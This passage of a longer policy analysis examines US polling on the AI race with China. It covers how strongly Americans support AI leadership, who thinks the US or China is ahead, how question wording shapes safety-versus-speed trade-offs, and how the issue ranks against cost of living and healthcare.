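The claim that the race argument has persuaded the public could mean four things. People might agree that American leadership in AI is important when asked, without having to give anything up for it. They might make it a priority, ranking it high among the issues that compete for attention or government action. They might accept sacrifices for it, such as higher electricity bills or weaker safety rules. Or they might vote on it, choosing a candidate because of what that candidate would do about AI and China.

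Suppose a pollster asks Carol, a retired school secretary in Indiana, how important it is for the United States to lead the world in AI. She says "very important" and means it, because she doesn't trust the Chinese government. When asked what Washington should be working on, she mentions grocery prices, her health insurance and the state of the roads, and doesn't think of AI. When asked whether companies should skip safety tests to stay ahead of China, she says no. In November she votes for the candidate who has promised to bring down insurance premiums, without knowing what either candidate thinks about AI. A politician who saw only her answer about leadership would count her as a supporter, but she doesn't treat AI leadership as a priority, wouldn't give up safety tests for it and doesn't vote on it.

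Someone might rank AI leadership below twenty other things and still happily pay a dollar a month for it. Someone who has never heard the race argument may also agree that America should lead in AI, since plenty of Americans would like their country to lead in most things.

Agreement is the easiest of the four to measure because a pollster needs only one question. The race argument also does better on agreement than on the other three.

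### How many people agree

The most enthusiastic answers come from *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by RAND, a nonprofit research institution. In spring 2025, RAND asked how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher. Thirteen percent chose the midpoint, and 15% chose a lower number. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing 6 or higher.

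The RAND researchers conclude that the public appears to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority". Their questions can't support that conclusion, because they didn't ask respondents about any other priority. On a rating scale, a person can give 10 to leading in AI, 10 to curing cancer and 10 to repairing bridges without having to choose between them. More than a third of people chose the top of the scale despite its strong label, so they do seem to think that AI leadership is critical to the country. But many other things are critical too, and the government can't put all of them first.

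The researchers also didn't ask about speed or regulation, and a respondent who gave a 10 might not want to win in the way the White House does. These answers bear mainly on one of the race argument's five premises, that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.

Americans' use of Chinese technology also suggests some caution about the 10s. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. A third of American adults said they used TikTok, despite repeated calls to shut it down on national security grounds. The people who downloaded DeepSeek may not be the people who were worried about China, and trying a free app is hardly disloyal. Still, millions of people did not make even the small sacrifice of avoiding a Chinese app for the sake of the race with China.

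TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found a similar level of concern. Of the 1,978 registered voters it surveyed that November, 69% said they would be concerned "if adversaries like China were winning the race on AI". TechNet, which paid for the poll, is a trade association for technology companies and has a stake in the result.

Their concern is unsurprising, since the statement describes China as an adversary and AI as a race that America is losing. But the figure is close to RAND's, so the loaded wording may not have made much difference. The poll also found that 75% of voters wanted a single national AI policy, which the industry has long wanted in place of state laws. But a national policy could be strict, so voters who worry about China and support such a policy aren't necessarily asking for light regulation.

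The most careful recent survey found much less enthusiasm than RAND's headline figure suggests. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on 3,488 adults interviewed that June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), which gives the exact wording and all the answers, shows that 22% said "extremely" and 21% said "very".

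RAND's 72% in 2025 and Pew's 43% in 2026 count different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that support for leading in AI fell. RAND's figure includes everyone above the middle of an 11-point scale, while Pew's includes only people who chose the top two of five answers. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" group brings the share of Americans who think leading matters to 77%, and support then seems to have risen. Support seems not to have changed if you compare Pew's 43% with the 44% who chose 9 or 10 in RAND's survey.

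The questions also differed. RAND asked about developing and using AI, while Pew asked only about developing it. RAND's strongest answer option mentioned the national interest, while Pew's was "extremely important". The two organisations also drew their respondents from different panels. Support may have fallen or risen between the two surveys, but measuring the change would require asking the same question twice.

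A third poll gives some support to Pew's figure as a measure of strong agreement. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. Slightly under half of adults said that competing with China was extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The question was again a little different, but it used the same answer labels as Pew's and the result was similar. Together, the polls suggest that about three-quarters of Americans think leading in AI matters at least somewhat, and somewhat less than half feel strongly about it.

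### Who agrees

Pew's national average conceals large differences between groups, above all between the young and the old.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |
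| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 36% | 25% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Some college or less | 39% | 35% | 24% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |

People aged 65 and over are more than twice as likely as people under 30 to say that leading in AI is extremely or very important. More people under 30 dismiss the goal than feel strongly about it. They may care more as they get older, but if they don't, support will gradually shrink. A single survey can't show which will happen. For now, the age gap probably helps politicians who use the race argument, because older Americans are more likely to vote.

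The gap between the parties is 20 points. The president has made AI dominance a personal cause, so some Republicans may be following him and some Democrats may be reacting against him. Pew Research Center notes that Joe Biden also wanted to keep AI technology away from China, so both parties have held this goal. Sixty-nine percent of Democrats say that leading is at least somewhat important, compared with 86% of Republicans.

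The RAND and Pew surveys found much the same differences between groups, although their overall levels aren't comparable. In both, men cared more about the US leading in AI than women did, older people more than younger ones, and people with no more than a high school diploma less than everyone else. Because the surveys used different scales and panels, the shared pattern is unlikely to be an accident.

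RAND also asked respondents to rate how well they knew AI applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars. Among people of the same sex, education and age, those who said they knew AI better also thought it more important for America to lead, but they were not noticeably more worried about China leading. The researchers infer that many people who want America to lead are thinking about what AI can do for them, while the worry about China comes from how people feel about China in general.

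This is a plausible reading, but other explanations would fit the same data. People who like technology may both use more AI and want their country to be good at it, without either one causing the other. The researchers didn't adjust for party, which makes a large difference in Pew's survey. They also asked people to rate their own familiarity, and some people rate themselves more generously than others. Young adults have taken up AI the fastest but care least about leading in it, so using AI a lot evidently isn't enough to make someone want America to win.

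If the researchers are right, the race argument combines two appeals that work on different people. People who know AI well respond to AI's promise. The other appeal is to distrust of China, which people may feel whether or not they have used a chatbot, and a commercial about Chinese AI may only repeat what they already believe about China.

### Who Americans think is ahead

Many Americans think their country is already behind China in AI, while advocates of the race argument usually say that it is ahead and must stay there. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure.

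If "developing AI" means building the most capable models, the most popular answer is wrong, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by about half a year. But people may not be thinking of frontier models. Someone who has seen videos of Chinese robots and automated ports might reasonably call China more advanced, and the scholars who emphasise diffusion would partly agree.

Women and Democrats are more likely than men and Republicans to think China is ahead in AI, but they care less about America leading. Among women, 41% think China is ahead, compared with 31% of men. Among Democrats, 43% think so, compared with 30% of Republicans. These are averages, and within each group the people who think China is ahead could still be the most worried. But telling people that America is losing won't necessarily make them want to race. Some may conclude that the race doesn't matter much, since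 life has gone on as before.

Another poll from the same month had very different results. Public First, a London research firm, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries which country was ahead in AI capability and innovation. The countries included Brazil, Nigeria and Poland as well as richer ones (GZERO Media, 2026). According to Futurism, 51% of the Americans said the United States was leading, 24% said China was, and 25% said they didn't know.

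About an eighth of Americans told Pew that their country is ahead of China in AI, while half told Public First that it is. Public First published its results only days before Pew began interviewing, so a change in opinion can't explain the gap. Part of the reason is that Pew let people say the two countries were about equal. Public First's three answers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for that answer. But even if the 18% who told Pew that the countries were equal had all chosen America instead, the American share would have risen only to 30%.

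The rest must come from the wording or the choice of respondents. "Innovation" may make people think of Silicon Valley, while "more advanced" may make them think of gadgets and infrastructure, though this is a guess. Whatever the reason, most Americans probably have no settled view about who is ahead, since a third say they aren't sure and the rest change their answers with the question. Politicians who say that China is about to overtake America are therefore not contradicting a firm public belief.

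Respondents in 11 of the 15 countries put China ahead, and the exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. Public First did not poll in China. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that at least 40% of people in Canada, Britain and France thought China was ahead, and that only 23% of Germans thought America was. The South China Morning Post (2026) notes that Chinese models nevertheless did worse on trust, which matters to anyone who defines winning as getting the rest of the world to use American technology.

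Americans are also pessimistic about the future. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) describes a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. Only 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years. In 1965, nearly half thought that America was ahead of Russia in space. Comparing the two polls is a little unfair, since it is easier to say who is ahead today than to be confident about the next decade. But the Action Plan's signatories like to compare AI to the space race, and the public doesn't seem to share the confidence they want that comparison to inspire.

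### Faster than China, but slower than now

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and Trump rejected the idea. In the middle of that month, CBS News and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,051 adults about both positions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think the United States needs to develop AI to be competitive and "must do so faster than China". It also reports that they want to slow AI development down, though very few want to stop it altogether.

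*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from later that month, in which 64% of adults said AI in the United States is developing too quickly. About a quarter said the pace is right, and 8% said it is too slow. The view that AI is developing too quickly is more common among Democrats (76%), but most Republicans (54%) share it.

This mood predates the AI companies' call for a slowdown in September. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that in February 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. In AP-NORC's poll, supporters of speed come to about a third of the public, even counting everyone who calls the current pace "about right." A defender of the race argument could fairly count them, because the current pace is already very fast.

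Someone can, without contradiction, want America to develop AI faster than China and also want it to slow down, because America could slow from its current pace and still move faster than China. For example, if America's AI were improving by 10 points a year and China's by 6, America could slow to 8 and still be faster.

Wanting America to move faster than China and wanting it to slow down are hard to reconcile if the respondent thinks China is already moving faster. If China is improving by 10 points a year and America by 6, America can't become the faster country by slowing down unless China slows down by more. A large share of Americans think China is ahead, and although a country can be ahead without moving faster, many of them probably think China is moving faster too. They can have both wishes only if someone restrains China.

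Amodei wants to restrain China by denying it chips, but an agreement is another way to do so. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed one on CBS's Sunday programme two days after the network finished its interviews. In CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026* (2026), Khanna says that "winning an AI war is like winning a nuclear war". He wanted Trump and Xi to ban AI that improves itself and to let international monitors check whether data centres were training models or only running them. He had also written to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, urging them to slow down along with the American ones, but none had replied.

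People may also have different parts of AI in mind when they answer the two questions. CBS News found that Americans expect AI to help with medical and scientific discoveries, but most worry that models will act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worry that people will use models to harm others. Someone could say yes to both questions because they want America to beat China to new cancer drugs but want companies to develop autonomous agents slowly.

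It's also possible that fewer people hold both views than the poll seems to suggest, because the two majorities may not be made up of the same people. If 60% of adults wanted to develop AI faster than China and 60% wanted to slow down, the share who wanted both could be anything from 20% to 60%. Some respondents may also have agreed with two statements that sounded sensible without asking how they fit together, since they didn't have to choose between them.

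However people reconcile the two answers, together they don't support the race argument. CBS found that more Americans want the government to restrict AI development than to promote it, and that people tend not to trust companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves. Most of the public accepts that America is competing with China and would like America to win, but leans toward slower development and more rules.

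Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the AP-NORC poll, objected to the argument that competing with China requires building AI fast. She told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why America couldn't be "more humane" about AI instead of reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Her answer doesn't show whether she would still want this if it meant falling behind. The people who told CBS that they wanted both a lead and a slower pace would have to choose between the two if China refused to slow down.

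## What people choose when the lead over China is set against safety

Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI and AI to be safe. A poll that lets respondents choose both shows little about what they would give up. A trade-off question makes them choose between, for example, safety rules and a lead over China.

In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's think tank. In the survey, 79% of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. When asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep its rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer such rules. At least 59% of adults therefore said both that the lead was important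 and that they would keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly.

Gallup's result is among the least favorable to the race argument in any poll. Other pollsters worded a similar question differently and found respondents much more evenly split.

### How the wording can decide the result

Carol, the retired school secretary, wouldn't let companies skip safety tests to stay ahead of China. Suppose three pollsters call her in the same week. The first asks whether the government should keep its current safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, and she says yes. The second asks whether strict new rules would be worth it if they might let China take the lead, and she isn't sure. The third asks whether America should halt all work on new models while China carries on, and she says no. Her views haven't changed, but the first pollster counts her as favoring safety, the second as undecided,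 and the third as favoring the race with China.

A trade-off question measures how many people choose each side of one particular trade-off, and the pollster decides what that trade-off is. The pollster also decides what each option is supposed to achieve, which option leaves things as they are, and whether respondents may say they aren't sure.

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI development, asked about speed and safety in a June 2024 poll, TIME reports. One question offered a choice between moving as fast as possible in order to be first and "taking a careful controlled approach", which meant holding back tools that terrorists or foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

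The other question had a far more ambitious safety option, in which America would use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system. Half of voters chose it, while 23% chose racing to outpace China. Both results come from one sample of 1,040 people, so neither the survey date nor the choice of respondents can explain why support for safety was about 25 points lower on this question, and the sponsor can't have been aiming for the lower number.

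Both options in the second question make use of the lead, so it isn't quite a choice between safety and the lead. Someone who distrusts Beijing could still choose the first option. In the same poll, 63% of voters wanted to ban exports of powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, so many of those who favoured caution about AI were also wary of China.

A pollster can also present China as a reason for safety rules. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked voters about cybersecurity requirements for AI. It told them that supporters think the requirements would protect vital systems from foreign adversaries like China, and that opponents think they would deter innovation. Voters backed the requirements by 64% to 15%. Republicans are usually keener on racing than Democrats, but 64% of each party wanted the requirements. Whether mentioning China pushes people towards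 speed depends on which option the pollster presents as the answer to China.

### Seven polls

Since 2024, at least seven pollsters have asked Americans to choose between safety and either speed or leadership. Besides the two already described, Fox News (2025) surveyed registered voters in December, most of them by telephone. Napolitan News Service (2026) paid for a March poll by RMG Research. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April poll by Change Research, where Swartz is head of product. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* covers an October poll that Hart Research Associates and Public Opinion Strategies conducted for CNBC.

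| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Safety option | Racing option | Safety to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute | 1,040 voters | Use America's advantage to stop any country building powerful AI, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements" | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% |
| 2025 | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | US adults | "Maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI "as quickly as possible", even if that means fewer such rules | 80% to 9% |
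| December 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | A "careful approach" to AI, to manage potential risks to the US | Rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% to 20% |
| March 2026 | Napolitan News Service | 1,000 registered voters | The bigger risk is letting companies develop AI "with limited government regulation" | The bigger risk is strict regulation that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" | 43% to 33% |
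| April 2026 | Change Research | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules for AI, even if China may take the lead | Protect the lead rather than adopt stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults | Ensure that AI is "developed safely and responsibly" | "Stay ahead of the rest of the world" | 73% to 23% |
| October 2026 | CNBC | 1,000 registered voters | Pause advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules | Continue, so as not to fall behind China | 52% to 32% |

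More people chose safety than racing every time pollsters asked. Even the smallest margin, 10 points in the Napolitan poll, is too large to be explained by sampling error. But the margin varies widely, with support for racing ranging from 9% to 33% and support for safety from 43% to 80%.

Undecided respondents don't account for the spread between the polls, which widens when they are excluded. Nearly a quarter of Napolitan's voters weren't sure, while Fox recorded almost nobody as undecided. Among respondents who chose a side, 10% favored racing in Gallup's survey, about 20% in Fox's, 24% in Reuters/Ipsos's, 32% in the AI Policy Institute's, 38% in CNBC's and 43% in Napolitan's.

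Counting only people who gave an answer also makes the Napolitan and Change Research polls easier to reconcile. In both polls, taken a month apart, respondents weighed strict rules against the risk that China would lead. Change Research found a majority for the rules. Napolitan found only 43% for them, but that was 57% of those who gave an answer. Swartz adds that even among Republicans, more wanted stricter rules than opposed them when the pollster mentioned the risk of losing the lead to China.

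### Whether the question names China

Fear of China is the obvious explanation for the higher racing figures. Gallup named no country, Reuters/Ipsos referred only to the rest of the world, and the Axios Harris 100 Poll didn't name China either. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 77% of that last poll's respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite the mistakes it might bring.

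Support for racing was 9%, 23% and 23% when pollsters didn't mention China, and 20%, 23%, 32% and 33% when they did. The average rises from 18% to 27%, which fits the idea that naming China raises support for racing. But the two sets of results overlap, and voters in the Fox poll, which mentioned China, were slightly less likely to favor speed than adults in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which didn't.

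A better method is to ask the same people twice, as America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, did in an undated survey from some time after 2022. At first, 66% of respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The pollsters then raised the threat of the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI and asked again. Support for allowing rapid development rose to 33%, and support for limits fell to 50%.

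This substantial 14-point rise is the best evidence that fear of China can move people towards the race argument. But merely mentioning China would probably have a smaller effect, because these respondents had just answered several questions about a Chinese threat, including one on whether Beijing would keep its promises. There was also no control group that answered the question twice without hearing about China. Some people may have changed their answer because they guessed what the pollsters wanted to hear, or because being asked again made them think their first answer was wrong.

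After all this, respondents still favored limits on AI by 17 points. While 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater danger to Americans than rapid development at home, only 33% then chose rapid development. So at least 10% of respondents thought the Chinese threat was greater and still did not choose rapid development.

### How much each option demands

The polls are more consistent when sorted by how demanding the safety option is. Gallup's option was only to keep existing rules, while those of Fox, Axios Harris and Reuters/Ipsos favoured care, patience or responsibility. These mild options got between 73% and 80% support. The demanding ones, which were strict regulation, a pause, and stopping every country from building powerful AI, got between 43% and 52%. Change Research's option, stricter rules, belongs with the demanding ones. Its reported support, "a majority", could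 be at the top of that range or well above it.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents put safe and responsible development ahead of keeping the lead, but only 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing. Few (13%) opposed slowing it, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. About a fifth of the public seems to favor safety in general but hesitates when it means going slower.

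The mild options are also vague. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup didn't explore which rules people wanted to keep. Since Congress has passed little AI regulation, many respondents may have been defending rules that don't exist. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so someone who only cares about hackers getting their medical records would have chosen the same option as someone who fears losing control of a superintelligence.

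The 80% support for a "careful approach" in Fox's poll is strong evidence that voters oppose rushing AI, but weaker evidence that they want regulation, since a careful approach doesn't require a law. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, slightly more than chose state governments or Congress, and about a tenth wanted no regulation. Many of the voters who want care would therefore leave it to companies to provide.

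The racing option also involves a tradeoff. In Gallup's survey, people who chose it had to accept fewer safety rules than they thought were already in place. In CNBC's, they only had to let companies carry on while Congress prepared rules, according to UA.News. Many people prefer to leave things as they are when they aren't sure. That would favor safety in Gallup's survey and racing in CNBC's, and each option did do much better in the survey where it meant less change.

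Polls that ask about the pace of AI without mentioning China give similar results. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* cites a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The 8% matches the share in AP-NORC's poll who called the pace too slow, so a little under a tenth of Americans seem to want to go faster than now or to cut rules. By the Los Angeles Times figures, 35% told AP-NORC that the pace was too slow or about right, close to the 32% who told CNBC that companies should continue. CNBC's poll mentioned China and AP-NORC's didn't, which suggests that mentioning China added little to CNBC's 32%.

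The Napolitan question, where racing did best, differs from the others in two more ways. RMG asked which risk was bigger rather than which policy was better, and someone may think strict regulation is the bigger risk but still want moderate rules. RMG also told voters that strict regulation might let China lead, but not what might go wrong if companies had little regulation. If it had said that limited regulation "might allow AI to help terrorists build weapons", the 10-point gap would probably have been wider.

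### Who answered, and when

The race argument is likely to do better among registered voters than among all adults, because voters are older on average and older people care more about leading in AI. In Fox's poll, too, voters aged 65 and over, men, and Republicans were more willing than others to forge ahead, though most of them still chose caution.

CNBC found one group that favored continuing. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% wanted companies to continue and 27% wanted a pause. Gallup's milder question had split the parties much less, with 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents wanting to keep the rules. Support for safety may therefore fall faster among Republicans than among Democrats as the safety option becomes more demanding. Trump had also been arguing publicly against a slowdown in the weeks before CNBC's poll, so some MAGA supporters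 may have chosen continuing out of support for him.

Timing is a weaker explanation. The two highest racing figures both come from 2026, after Gallup's survey, but Americans' opinion of AI worsened over the same period. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. When Napolitan News Service asked whether programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America, "good" led by 20 points in July 2025, but the two answers were level by March 2026. According to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos in October 2026 that AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, about the same as in August 2025.

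People may have become more worried about China at the same time, and this may have outweighed their growing dislike of AI. The polls can't rule that out because no pollster repeated exactly the same trade-off question. Change Research came closest. It found majority support for stricter rules in March 2025, even if American companies became less competitive globally, and again in April 2026, even if China might take the lead.

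The sponsors' preferences don't explain the pattern either. The Special Competitive Studies Project co-sponsored the survey in which racing had the least support, even though it exists to help America compete with its rivals. The AI Policy Institute wants more caution, but its 2024 poll found less support for caution than Fox's did.

Every pollster in the table who named China surveyed voters, and the two who left it out surveyed all adults. The higher support for racing among voters could therefore come from the mention of China, from the kind of people who register to vote, or from both. The two polls of adults also offered mild safety options, which could account for some of the difference. Comparisons within single surveys are more reliable, and they show that wording alone can move support for safety by around 20 points and that a series of questions about China can move it by 16.

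A pollster could settle the matter cheaply by randomly dividing one large sample into four groups. The question would mention China for two groups and "other countries" for the other two. In each pair, one group would choose between racing and existing rules, and the other between racing and a pause. Any difference between the groups would then come from the wording.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) partly addresses this question. In June 2026 the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies, presented each option with the strongest objection to it, and worded several of the questions in more than one way. Voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, and the institute says this held however it framed the choice. The results are not conclusive, because the institute is an advocacy group describing its own poll of an online opt-in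 panel. But the poll also covered barring states from regulating AI, a policy that AI companies have pursued in the name of competing with China. Only 16% of voters, and only 20% of Republicans, supported it.

### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

An ordinary trade-off question also can't show which part of an option people object to. Someone who rejects "strict government regulation" may object to the strictness or to the government. A conjoint experiment deals with this by varying several features of a policy at once. Researchers choose each feature of a proposal at random, show people two proposals at a time, and ask which one they prefer. Because the features are random, proposals that aim at safety are on average the same in all other respects as proposals that aim at innovation. If people choose the safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason.

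Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment of this kind in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. Every participant judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on its use in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal would regulate AI to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

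In the United States, aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 16.8 percentage points, from about 42% to about 58%. The effect was larger in Britain (22.2 points) and Germany (21.0), and smaller in South Africa (14.2), Brazil (9.3) and India (3.0). In China it was only 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Across all seven countries, the effect was 12.5 points.

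These figures understate how strongly people prefer one aim to the other. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice, and safety proposals in those pairs won half the time by definition. If *q* is how often Americans chose safety over innovation when the two aims differed, then 0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *q* = 58.4%, so *q* is about 65%. That is within the range of the polls once you leave out the undecided. The same calculation for China gives 51%.

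The purpose of the rules mattered about six times as much to Americans as who wrote them. Support for a proposal in the United States was only 2.8 points lower when technology firms wrote the rules instead of the government, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. This makes it less likely that a general dislike of government explains the weaker results for strict regulation in polls like Napolitan's.

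The Chinese participants agreed more strongly than anyone else that AI needs regulation, scoring 5.59 on a seven-point scale against 5.40 in the United States. They also had by far the strongest preference for rules written by the government, and wanted them to be national. They seem to want their government to regulate AI and not to mind much which aim it chooses. Their answers suggest that Beijing is under less public pressure to put safety first, but their support for regulation makes this weaker evidence for the race argument than it might seem. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in China and India may put more weight on economic growth. Some participants in an authoritarian country may also have been careful about what they told a survey company.

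Lundgren and Tallberg didn't mention a race with China, which is the main limit on what their experiment can show about the race argument. "Technological innovation" could mean new medicines or better phones as easily as beating a rival. The questions about warfare came closest. Before answering them, people read that some see military AI as a way to gain advantages on the battlefield, and that others worry about arms races and human responsibility. Across the seven countries, the safety effect was slightly larger for warfare (13.7 points) than for the workplace (12.1) or policing (11.8). Reading about military advantage alongside the dangers didn't make people more willing to put innovation first.

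Inattention is also a problem in online surveys. More than four in ten of the American participants failed a test of whether they were reading the questions to the end. But the test was hard, and across the seven countries the results were slightly stronger among people who passed it, so careless answers probably made the preference for safety look weaker than it was.

Participants with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs gave less weight to safety than those with none of these. The effect of aiming at safety was 8.5 points smaller among them. Most officials, investors and executives belong to this group, so they may hear more sympathy for speed from their colleagues than they would from the public.

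### Choosing safety in a survey is free

The pollster tells respondents that rules may slow AI down or let China take the lead, but those who choose safety won't lose a job or a war because of their answer. A Chinese lead is also hard to picture, while "safely and responsibly" sounds like common sense. A defender of the race argument can reasonably say that people living with the consequences of falling behind would choose differently, and that leaders sometimes have to act on dangers the public hasn't felt yet. Better wording can't answer this objection, because it applies to any question about a future harm.

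The objection that poll respondents don't have to live with their answers applies equally to results that favour the race argument, such as the 43% of adults who told Pew Research Center (2026) that leading in AI is extremely or very important. Anyone who dismisses the trade-off polls for this reason has to dismiss the agreement polls too, and a trade-off question at least makes people choose between two goals, if only hypothetically. Respondents who choose racing also won't have to clean up after an accident that better rules might have prevented. The objection makes all these numbers less certain, but we can't tell from it which are too high.

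Some respondents may also not believe that they are giving anything up. Someone can choose strict rules "even if" China takes the lead while thinking that it won't, and it is disputed whether moderate rules would make America lose its lead. We can then infer little from that answer about what they would choose if they were convinced that the rules would put China ahead. The people who changed their minds in the America's New Majority Project survey may have been in this position.

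CNBC came closer to testing whether people would accept the downsides of their choice, but only for racing. It asked roughly half of its sample about having an AI data centre within ten miles of their home. Sixty-three percent of voters were against it and 13% were in favour. Even among MAGA supporters, most of whom wanted companies to continue developing advanced AI, only 29% would support a data centre nearby and 40% would oppose it. These subgroups are small, so the figures are rough, but support for racing seems to shrink when people would have to live near a data centre. A fair poll would also ask supporters of a pause whether they would wait several more years for a cancer drug, and support for a pause might fall too.

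## How competition with China ranks beside prices, healthcare and jobs

Pollsters who ask about AI and China often reach people who haven't thought about either for weeks. Critics of the race argument think this is its main weakness: most Americans have no need to reject it, because they are busy worrying about other things. Written out, the critics' reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

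1. People judge a policy by what it does about their most pressing problems.
2. Their most pressing problems are household costs and healthcare.
3. People who make the race argument offer nothing on either.

Therefore the race argument doesn't move the public.

In a January 2026 interview for Axios' *Sen. Mark Kelly*, Senator Mark Kelly said of the race with China, "I don't think that message is resonating", because people are dealing with rising costs. He wanted politicians to deal first with affordability, meaning whether people can pay for housing, food, energy, healthcare and other basics. He said you can tell parents that AI will one day solve all sorts of medical problems, but if they can't afford for their child to play soccer, that is the problem they have.

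Kelly wants American AI to succeed and other countries to adopt American AI infrastructure, which is close to David Sacks's definition of winning. But he says competition with China is a poor argument for reaching voters. As a Democrat, he had a political reason to say this, and in the same answer he accused Trump of neglecting the issues that matter to Americans. He cited no polls, so his claim needs checking.

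Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) had already said that the public "hasn't yet bought into the narrative" of an AI race, but its reasons were different from Kelly's. Many users saw no clear need for AI, and others expected it to kill jobs and spread bad information. If Kelly is right that people are distracted, they might accept the race argument once prices fall, but lower prices won't persuade people who dislike AI.

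### What Americans call most important

An open-ended question is the best test of the second premise, because respondents have to think of the answer themselves. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In September 2026, 17% named the cost of living, 15% the economy in general and 5% healthcare, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. One percent named technology, which presumably includes AI, and too few named China to register.

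In July, Pew Research Center asked voters what they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). Among them, 29% gave an economic answer, and about half of that group mentioned the cost of living or affordability. Healthcare got 5% and foreign policy 4%.

Other pollsters give respondents a list of issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), voters rated 16 issues one at a time. Rowland's *Poll* describes a survey for the news service The Center Square in which voters picked their top three issues from 21. Gallup asked how important 11 topics were to people's votes, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*.

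| Poll | What voters or adults did | Economy and prices | Healthcare | AI or technology | China or foreign affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | Named the country's most important problem | Cost of living 17%, economy 15% | 5% | 1% | China: too few to register |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Said what candidates should discuss | 29% | 5% | – | Foreign policy 4% |
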